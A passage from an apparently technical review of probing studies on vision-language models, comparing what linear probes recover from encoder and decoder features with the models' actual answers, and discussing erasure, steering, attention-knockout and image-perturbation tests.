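The choice of tokens is the most likely reason for the conflict. If so, LLaVA still has much of the class information when it starts generating its answer, and the low scores of the answer-token probes do not show that the decoder has destroyed it. Training a probe on the last question token with Chandhok and colleagues' pictures and prompts would test this.

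### Simple shapes and scatter plots

Rare names cannot explain errors on questions whose answers are "yes" or "2". In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks that people find trivial, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. They also trained probes on averaged patch vectors from before and after the projection layer in two small models: Phi-3.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, which uses a SigLIP encoder.

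| Model and task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, line crossings | 33.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5, two circles | 50.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, line crossings | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, two circles | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

The features hold the information, and a linear classifier can still extract it after the projection layer. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that models fail because the encoder processes the picture before the question is available. Their probes are evidence against this explanation for these two tasks, because they scored nearly perfectly using features computed without the question.

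The probes and the models were not tested in exactly the same way. The researchers generated 11,100 new circle pictures and 6,300 new line pictures for the probes, but scored the models' answers on the original benchmark pictures. They also trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples, and the choice of examples affected the results. A probe trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped also classified clearer cases perfectly, but a probe trained on clear cases did poorly on close ones. A rule learned from obvious examples can therefore miss a fine distinction that the features contain. A vision-language model may have learned such a rule if most of its training pictures show obvious cases, and many models did improve when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved overlapping shapes apart.

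*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* attributes the errors to the transfer of information from the vision component to the language component. It tested LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. All three models counted a single point correctly every time and never counted 16 points correctly. Probes recovered the points' coordinates from the image encoders even when the models stated them wrongly.

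The researchers then added the correct coordinates to the prompt. Performance improved substantially on questions about one or a few points, so the decoders could do the necessary arithmetic when given the numbers as text. On questions about many points, such as whether two variables are correlated, the coordinates generally made the answers worse. Models may answer those questions from the overall shape of the plot, and a long list of numbers could interfere with this. An error in the handoff from encoder to decoder therefore explains failures on questions about a few points better than failures on questions about many.

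### Comparing encoders and answers without trained probes

A trained probe always has an advantage because it learns from labels. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, largely avoid this advantage by computing answers from the encoder's features with fixed rules. For example, to find which marked point in a second picture matches a marked point in the first, they choose the one whose patch vector is most similar. Only their depth test uses a trained component, a network that predicts the distance of every part of the picture.

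The experiments used four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on ImageNet classification. Each supplied features to a model that used Vicuna as its language decoder. The table averages the published scores over the four encoders. For the blind baseline, the model received a blank image.

| Task | Answer computed from features | Guessing | Features | Model's answers | Blind answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
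| Match parts of similar objects | Most similar patch | 25% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match points in the same scene | Most similar patch | 25% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts with the same function | Most similar patch | 25% | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Choose the nearer object | Trained depth network | 50% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Choose the painting in the same style | Most similar texture statistics | 50% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
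| Find the different 3D object | Least similar class token | 32.5% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

On the three matching tasks and the 3D task, the models did at most about a point better with the picture than without it. Their choices also followed the same pattern with and without it, often strongly favoring "A". If "A" is rarely the right answer, this preference can push a score below chance, as on the function-matching task.

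Training labels cannot explain the gap on the five tasks without training, but the fixed rules have another advantage because the researchers built the task into them. For matching points, the program locates the marked points and compares only the patches there, while the model has to read the point labels, understand the question and find the points itself. The pictures were also only 224 pixels high, and the model received them stitched into one input. On the 3D task, Fu and colleagues tried three other models that accept separate pictures. Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, but LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed close to chance.

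DINOv2 had the best features in five of the six tasks, but the model built on it gave the best answers in none. This conflicts with Tong and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 features improve LLaVA's answers, although the two studies used different questions and training. Fu and colleagues describe training only the projection layer, so Vicuna never learned to work with image vectors. This may matter most for encoders trained without captions, such as DINOv2. But Fu and colleagues' main finding does not depend on this design, because they saw a similar gap between features and answers in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

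Fu and colleagues also applied the fixed rules to the image vectors inside the decoder, on four of the tasks. The scores generally held up through the projection layer and most of the decoder, although DINOv2's fell sharply in the final layer on two tasks. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, similarly found that PaliGemma-3B's image vectors changed little from layer to layer in the first part of the decoder. That study used only 100 pictures, and vectors that stay similar may still lose small details. Both results concern the positions of the image tokens, and information can remain there without reaching the token from which the model computes its answer.

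### What retraining each component shows

Fu and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help, as it should if the models merely misunderstood the task. They put one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the question and adjusted them on 1,000 examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy improved only slightly, and more vectors brought little further gain.

They then trained the encoder, the projection layer or the decoder on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time so that no component had an advantage in size. Training the decoder raised accuracy most on most tasks. The decoder also began to pay more attention to the marked points. Its preference for particular answers weakened, which Fu and colleagues measured with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

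TV = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the share of the model's answers that are a, and q(a) is the share of correct answers that are a. If four answers are equally often correct and the model always outputs "A", the distance is 0.75. For matching points in the same scene, the distance was 0.49 before training. It fell to 0.12 after training the decoder and to 0.36 after training the projection layer, but was 0.50 after training the encoder.

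Fu and colleagues conclude that the decoder is the bottleneck, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that training the projection layer alone was enough. The tasks can explain the difference. LLaVA's projection layer transforms each patch vector separately, so it can turn the features of a beagle into input from which the decoder produces "beagle", but it cannot compare two patches. Matching points requires relating patches to each other and to the labels in the question, which only the decoder can do. Zhang and colleagues also had many more labelled pictures.

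The component that improves most with training is not necessarily the one at fault, because a decoder can learn to make up for a poor projection layer, and a projection layer can learn to supply vectors that suit an unchanged decoder. The experiments do show that the encoder's existing features are good enough for much better answers in naming objects and in most of Fu and colleagues' tasks.

### Document questions and the best-layer gap

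In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida probed every layer of the language decoders in Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. The models answered yes-or-no questions about shapes and colours, words, page layouts and charts. For every model and task, the best probe scored higher than the model's answers, and it often came from a layer before the last one.

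Kawasaki and colleagues also fine-tuned all layers of Qwen2.5-VL's decoder on each task, then measured the gap again:

| Task | Answers before | Best probe before | Gap before | Answers after | Best probe after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes and colours | 68.0% | 92.8% | 24.8 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 4.3 |
| Words | 54.4% | 79.8% | 25.4 | 68.1% | 84.4% | 16.3 |
| Page layout | 66.5% | 92.9% | 26.4 | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 |
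| Charts | 63.3% | 70.5% | 7.1 | 66.5% | 72.2% | 5.6 |

The second comparison is fairer because the model, like the probe, has now trained on the task. This training closes more than four-fifths of the gap on shapes and colours, so most of that gap came from a lack of task training, but almost two-thirds of the gap on words remains. Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that a lack of fine-tuning cannot explain the whole gap. However, they trained the model only lightly, with a very low learning rate and about 490 updates, assuming ten passes through all 100,000 training questions in batches of 2,048. Longer training might have closed more of the gap.

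They recommend training the middle layers, where probe accuracy rises most. Training only those layers beat training all layers on shapes and words, but was slightly worse on page layout and charts. The best of their ten training schemes differed from task to task.

Choosing the best layer on the test questions probably inflates the score only slightly here. Qwen2.5-VL 32B has 64 decoder layers to choose from, and with 10,000 test questions, luck could add at most about one point to the best score. That matters little for a gap of 25 points but more for the 7-point gap on charts, which had only 6,111 test questions.

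The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the questions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, got wrong, which removed 78% of the original set. Suppose the larger model answers 95% of all questions correctly and makes mistakes only where the smaller one does. Of every 100 questions, 22 remain, and the larger model gets 5 of those wrong, so its score falls to 77%. The probe trains on the remaining questions and can adapt to them. The measured gap between the probe and the larger model may therefore be much larger than on ordinary questions, especially if the larger model is from the same family as the smaller one.

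The filter can also make the answers to yes-or-no questions predictable. If the researchers applied it to the same questions, the correct answer is always the opposite of the small model's answer. A probe could then learn to detect whatever led the small model to its answer and predict the opposite. In the word task, the false questions use the small model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian", so a probe could also learn that misspelt words usually mean "no". Training a probe on the questions alone would show how much the misspellings help.

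Probes on the image tokens scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because they lack the question, as in the spatial test. The picture comes first in the input, so its vectors are the same for "Is the background black?" and "Is the background white?". This explanation is simpler than supposing that the decoder lacks the visual information, and Kawasaki and colleagues mention it along with the effect of averaging. The last token comes after both the picture and the question, and probes on it did best on many of the tasks.

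### Evidence from 2026 models and studies

The photograph-quality ratings from Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-27B showed that the gap persists in newer open-weight models. It is less clear how the much larger open-weight models compare.

Medical models can have weak features and also use them poorly in their answers. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models that answer "no" when asked about a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray. Probes on the state from which these models answer detected the condition better than chance, but less well than probes on models that answered correctly.

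The same study shows how a probe can rely on a substitute for the condition it is meant to detect. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. When the researchers limited the positive cases in one dataset to those without a drain, the probe's score for the model Lingshu fell from 0.786 to 0.598, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That subset had only 92 images, and the paper bases its main conclusion on a second dataset with cleaner labels.

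A model may also represent the parts of an answer without being able to combine them. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 just before they began to answer. The probes identified the items in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A high probe score on each item therefore does not show that the model has computed the whole answer but fails to output it.

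Specialised training does not always make information easier to extract. In *MedProb* (2026), probes for medical questions were more accurate on the general model Qwen3-VL-30B than on the medical model MediX-R1-30B at almost every layer, and the difference grew again in the final layers.

Answers can also be more accurate than probes. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists the five visual concepts on which a model's answers most outperformed linear readouts of its averaged visual tokens. The answers were at least 93% accurate on each concept, while the best readout, with 16 labelled examples, reached at most 67%. Three of the concepts describe part of a person, such as the hair or face, which covers only a few tokens. The paper suggests that averaging dilutes this information.

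## Whether a model uses the information a probe finds

A probe can succeed by using information that the rest of the model does not use. To find out whether an answer depends on that information, researchers have to change the features or the image and check whether the answer changes.

Simple arithmetic can show whether CLIP's matching uses the information a probe finds. In the earlier example of pictures with two or three cats, the coordinate y held the count and s held the background, and matching depended only on s. Setting y to 0 in every picture lowers the best linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 50% but does not change any of the matching answers. A language decoder is too complicated for this kind of calculation, so researchers have to run experiments.

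### Erasing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the language model BERT by erasure. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and then removed the part of every vector x that lay along the probe's weights. For a single weight vector w, this gives

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

After the first removal, other directions in the vectors may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on the cleaned vectors and repeated the removal until a probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

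Removing any direction can damage a vector, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy on this task was 94% before any directions were removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
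| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the more common label, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical role matters for word prediction, but the control weakens that conclusion because removing information at random did nearly as much damage.

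Erasure can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. In the version of the cat example where the background predicts the count 80% of the time, a new probe can still score 80% after the researcher erases y, so the procedure erases s as well. Accuracy on matching then falls from 80% to chance, which looks like evidence that matching used the count, even if it used only the background.

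Elazar and colleagues check for such damage by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that erasing the property is enough to explain the drop. But this check would miss the problem with the cats, because the retrained layer could answer from the restored count.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the method removes only what a linear probe can read. When the researchers erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had made most of the information linearly readable again.

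*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies a less selective version of this method to vision-language models. It replaces the vectors on which probes do well with the dataset's average vector. This removes everything specific to the picture at those positions, so a drop in accuracy shows that the positions matter, but not which property the model relied on.

### Adding a direction

A steering test adds a direction to the features instead of removing one. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) applied this test to LLaVA-NeXT, using a version whose decoder has 7 billion weights. Linear probes on the averaged image vectors inside the decoder classified ImageNet pictures about as well as classifiers trained directly on features from self-supervised image encoders.

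To steer the model, they picked random pairs of ImageNet classes and subtracted the average vector of one class from that of the other. They added the difference, at various strengths, to every image position in one layer. The main text describes 50 pairs and the appendix describes 200. GPT-4o-mini rated how coherent the answers were and how far they had moved towards the target class. Its ratings agreed well with people's judgements.

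Steering changed the answers in predictable ways. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. Directions derived from class names rather than pictures worked no better than random ones. The answers therefore depend on the particular direction in which the image vectors are changed.

This still does not show that the decoder relies on those directions for ordinary pictures. The difference between two class averages includes everything that tends to differ between the classes, such as the background, and the added vector may be stronger than any that a real picture would produce.

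Rajaram and colleagues also set all the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions when done in the early layers but barely affected their coherence after layer 12. They conclude that the decoder has transferred the image information to the text positions by then. If so, the information that Fu and colleagues found in the image vectors of later layers may have no effect on the answer. But a fluent description of the wrong object also counts as coherent, so the experiment could have missed a loss of visual detail.

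A steering test also needs a blind baseline, in which the model gets no real picture, to check whether a gain in accuracy comes from using visual information. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified vertical relations with 94% accuracy, while the model's answers were 59% accurate and guessing would give 50%. Applying a projection to the model's internal vectors raised the accuracy of its answers to 79%. Nearly all of that gain must have come from something other than the picture, because the same projection raised accuracy by 20.5 points with the real pictures and 19.1 points with a blank grey one.

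Another way to test whether a model uses the information is to steer it towards a wrong answer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), steering towards the wrong quarter of the picture lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 percentage points in nine of ten models that answered directly. One Qwen model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. The effect varied with the prompt format, so a result for direct answers may not hold when a model reasons in writing first.

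*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) adds a useful control, a steering vector of the same length that does not change the probe's output. But one of its measurements is how far steering shifts the probe's estimate of an object's position. The researchers chose the steering direction to shift that estimate, so the shift is not evidence that the model uses the position information.

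The result of an intervention also depends on which vectors the researcher changes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swaps image vectors between pictures and finds that the background vectors also carry the order of the objects. Swapping only the vectors at the objects' positions would therefore underestimate how much the model uses this information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that intervening on the last token alone leaves 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, because visual information is spread over many tokens.

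### Blocking attention

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from receiving information from others. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) used it in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* to study how LLaVA-1.5 and similar models recognise parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch of fur is hard to identify as an ear without seeing the rest of the cat. Their dataset had 567 photographs with 2,840 marked parts.

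They did not score the models' answers. Instead they applied the decoder's output weights, which normally turn its final vectors into word probabilities, to the image vectors in every layer. This technique is called the logit lens. If the part's name ranks r-th among the V tokens of the vocabulary, the score is

score = 1 − ln r / ln V

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token ranked eighth scores 0.8. The three main models averaged about 0.8 or higher when scored on the best patch for each part.

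The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of each part and the rest of the picture. In the 13-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5, blocking it only in the decoder lowered the score slightly, while blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder caused a large drop. Blocking it only in the encoder avoided most of that drop, so the decoder must have supplied much of the missing context.

The decoder thus acts as a backup, which a test of the decoder alone would not reveal. It compensated almost completely when the block covered only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, though the part names became readable in later decoder layers than usual. It could not compensate fully for longer blocks, and smaller decoders recovered less. Likewise, if an erasure leaves the answer unchanged, the reason may be only that the model can get the information another way.

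Takishita and colleagues conclude that a language decoder can rebuild poor visual features. Their design made this easier, because the encoder still processed the surrounding patches normally and the decoder could draw on those. A decoder would find it harder to compensate for an encoder that gave poor features for the whole picture.

### Changing the picture

Changing the picture avoids the risk of giving the decoder vectors that no picture could produce. The earlier result from Zhang, in which probes detected a blur that rarely changed the answer, comes from a test of this kind. An object detector finds the region that the question is about, and the test blurs it. The sensitivity of the model's output is

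VSI = KL(f(x, q) ‖ f(x_blurred, q))

where f gives the probabilities of the next token for picture x and question q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples had a value below 0.05.

For the probe test, Zhang selected the 83 of 200 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B's sensitivity was below 0.05. The clean and blurred versions of each picture were kept together, either in the probe's training data or in its test data. Zhang used more sensitive samples from the same 200 as a control.

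| Model | Probe, 83 insensitive samples | Answer changed, same samples | Probe, sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 2.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 6.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 8.4% | 88.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 6.0% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 10.8% | 90.6% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 8.4% | 87.6% |

Zhang subtracts the second column from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But a probe performing at chance would be right half the time, which would produce a gap of 39 to 48 points. The low rate for Qwen3-VL-8B also follows from how Zhang chose the samples. Zhang did not select the samples for the other five models, so their results are better evidence. The blur was also easier to detect in the sensitive samples, so answers on those samples may have changed more often partly because the blur altered the pictures more.

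The probe detects the blur, not the correct answer to the question. A blurred spoon may still be recognisable, in which case "yes" is still the correct answer when the question asks whether the picture contains a spoon. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 89.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions about the presence of objects. The experiment shows that a visible change often does not affect the output, but it does not show that the model failed to use information it needed.

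A stronger test is to change the image so that the correct answer changes too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* replaces each chest X-ray with one from another patient who has the opposite diagnosis. It measures the share of answers that change, then subtracts the share that change after a slight rotation, a small brightness change and image compression, which should not affect the diagnosis. The difference across seven findings was 46 percentage points for Lingshu, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, and 8 for Qwen2.5-VL.

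### Collapsed lungs that models do not report

The same study examines the internals of models that never report a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). It used 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays from each of two datasets, ChestX-ray14 and SIIM-ACR. The ChestX-ray14 labels come from written reports, while radiologists outlined every collapsed lung in SIIM-ACR. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 positive cases in each dataset, including the 144 largest in SIIM-ACR.

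The researchers trained linear probes on each model's last-layer state at the token from which it answers. They also ranked the ChestX-ray14 images by the model's yes-no margin, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

| Model | Cases reported, SIIM-ACR | Probe, SIIM-ACR | Probe, ChestX-ray14 | Yes-no margin, ChestX-ray14 |
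|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 86.1% | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.841 |
| MedGemma | 47.0% | 0.891 | 0.819 | 0.795 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 0% | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0.716 | 0.545 | 0.586 |

On the cleaner SIIM-ACR labels, probes on the two failing models scored well above chance. The study also probed every layer and found that the signal in the failing models was strongest in the early layers (the first, for Qwen2.5-VL) and weakened towards the output. In Lingshu it peaked around layer 27, and in MedGemma between layers 19 and 24.

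The drop in score from Qwen2.5-VL's best layer to its last layer could be due to chance. On ChestX-ray14, the best layer scored 0.578 when the researchers chose it without using the test images. The last layer scored 0.545, with a 95% interval from 0.507 to 0.583.

The study concludes that the models represent the condition internally but suppress it at the output. On ChestX-ray14, however, the yes-no margin of both failing models ranks the cases slightly better than the probe does. The information the probe found had already reached the output scores, and the models answered "no" every time because even their highest scores for "yes" were too low to change the answer. The same comparison on SIIM-ACR, where the probes do much better, would be more informative.

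### A stricter definition of hidden knowledge

Research on language models offers a definition that takes output scores into account. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by ranking possible answers to a question. For a given way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

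An external score can use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The researchers tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The external scores were the model's probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

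One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Matching each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by the answer's probability, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score, with the advantage ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

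A general tendency to answer "True" cannot create hidden knowledge under this definition, because K depends only on the order of the answers. Such a tendency can still greatly lower accuracy. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model always answered "yes". A probe reached an AUC of 0.964, and the model's own yes-no margin reached 0.887. Moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" by a fixed amount, fitted on other logical structures, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was less than 0.01 higher than the margin's.

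Villuri and colleagues distinguish a misplaced threshold from concealed information, which a probe can read but the output scores do not reflect. If the probe and the output scores both fail, there is no sign that the model worked out the answer. Their tests used only synthetic text and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the proportions of these cases may differ for images.

### What an equivalent test for images would need

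An image version would score the same candidate answers both externally and internally. For a photograph of a beagle, the candidates should include the wrong breeds the model tends to name. The external scores should include the likelihood of each name, the likelihood after subtracting the text-only prior, and the probability of "yes" when the researcher asks the model whether the name is right. The internal score would come from a probe on the decoder's state after it has processed the picture, the question and the candidate.

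The probe must not learn the answers from its training labels. An ordinary breed probe learns from labelled photographs which dogs are called beagles. If the model never learned that name, its features may still separate beagles from other dogs, but it has no knowledge of the name that it could be failing to use. A researcher could make a fairer probe by training it to tell right names from wrong ones on some breeds and testing it on others. Repeating the test with a blank picture would show how much of the probe's ranking of names comes from the text alone.

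The seven-model comparison is far from this design, because it compares a probe trained on the test's own classes with a single final answer. The medical study comes closer, since it scores the same X-rays with a probe on the hidden state and with the yes-no margin. But its probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled cases of collapsed lung. Training the probe on other findings, such as fluid around the lung, and testing it on collapsed lungs would remove that advantage.

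Such a test would also address a narrower question than a probe on visual features does. If the internal score were more accurate than the generated answer, the loss would have to occur between the decoder's state and its output. If it were not, the encoder might still hold information that the decoder failed to extract.
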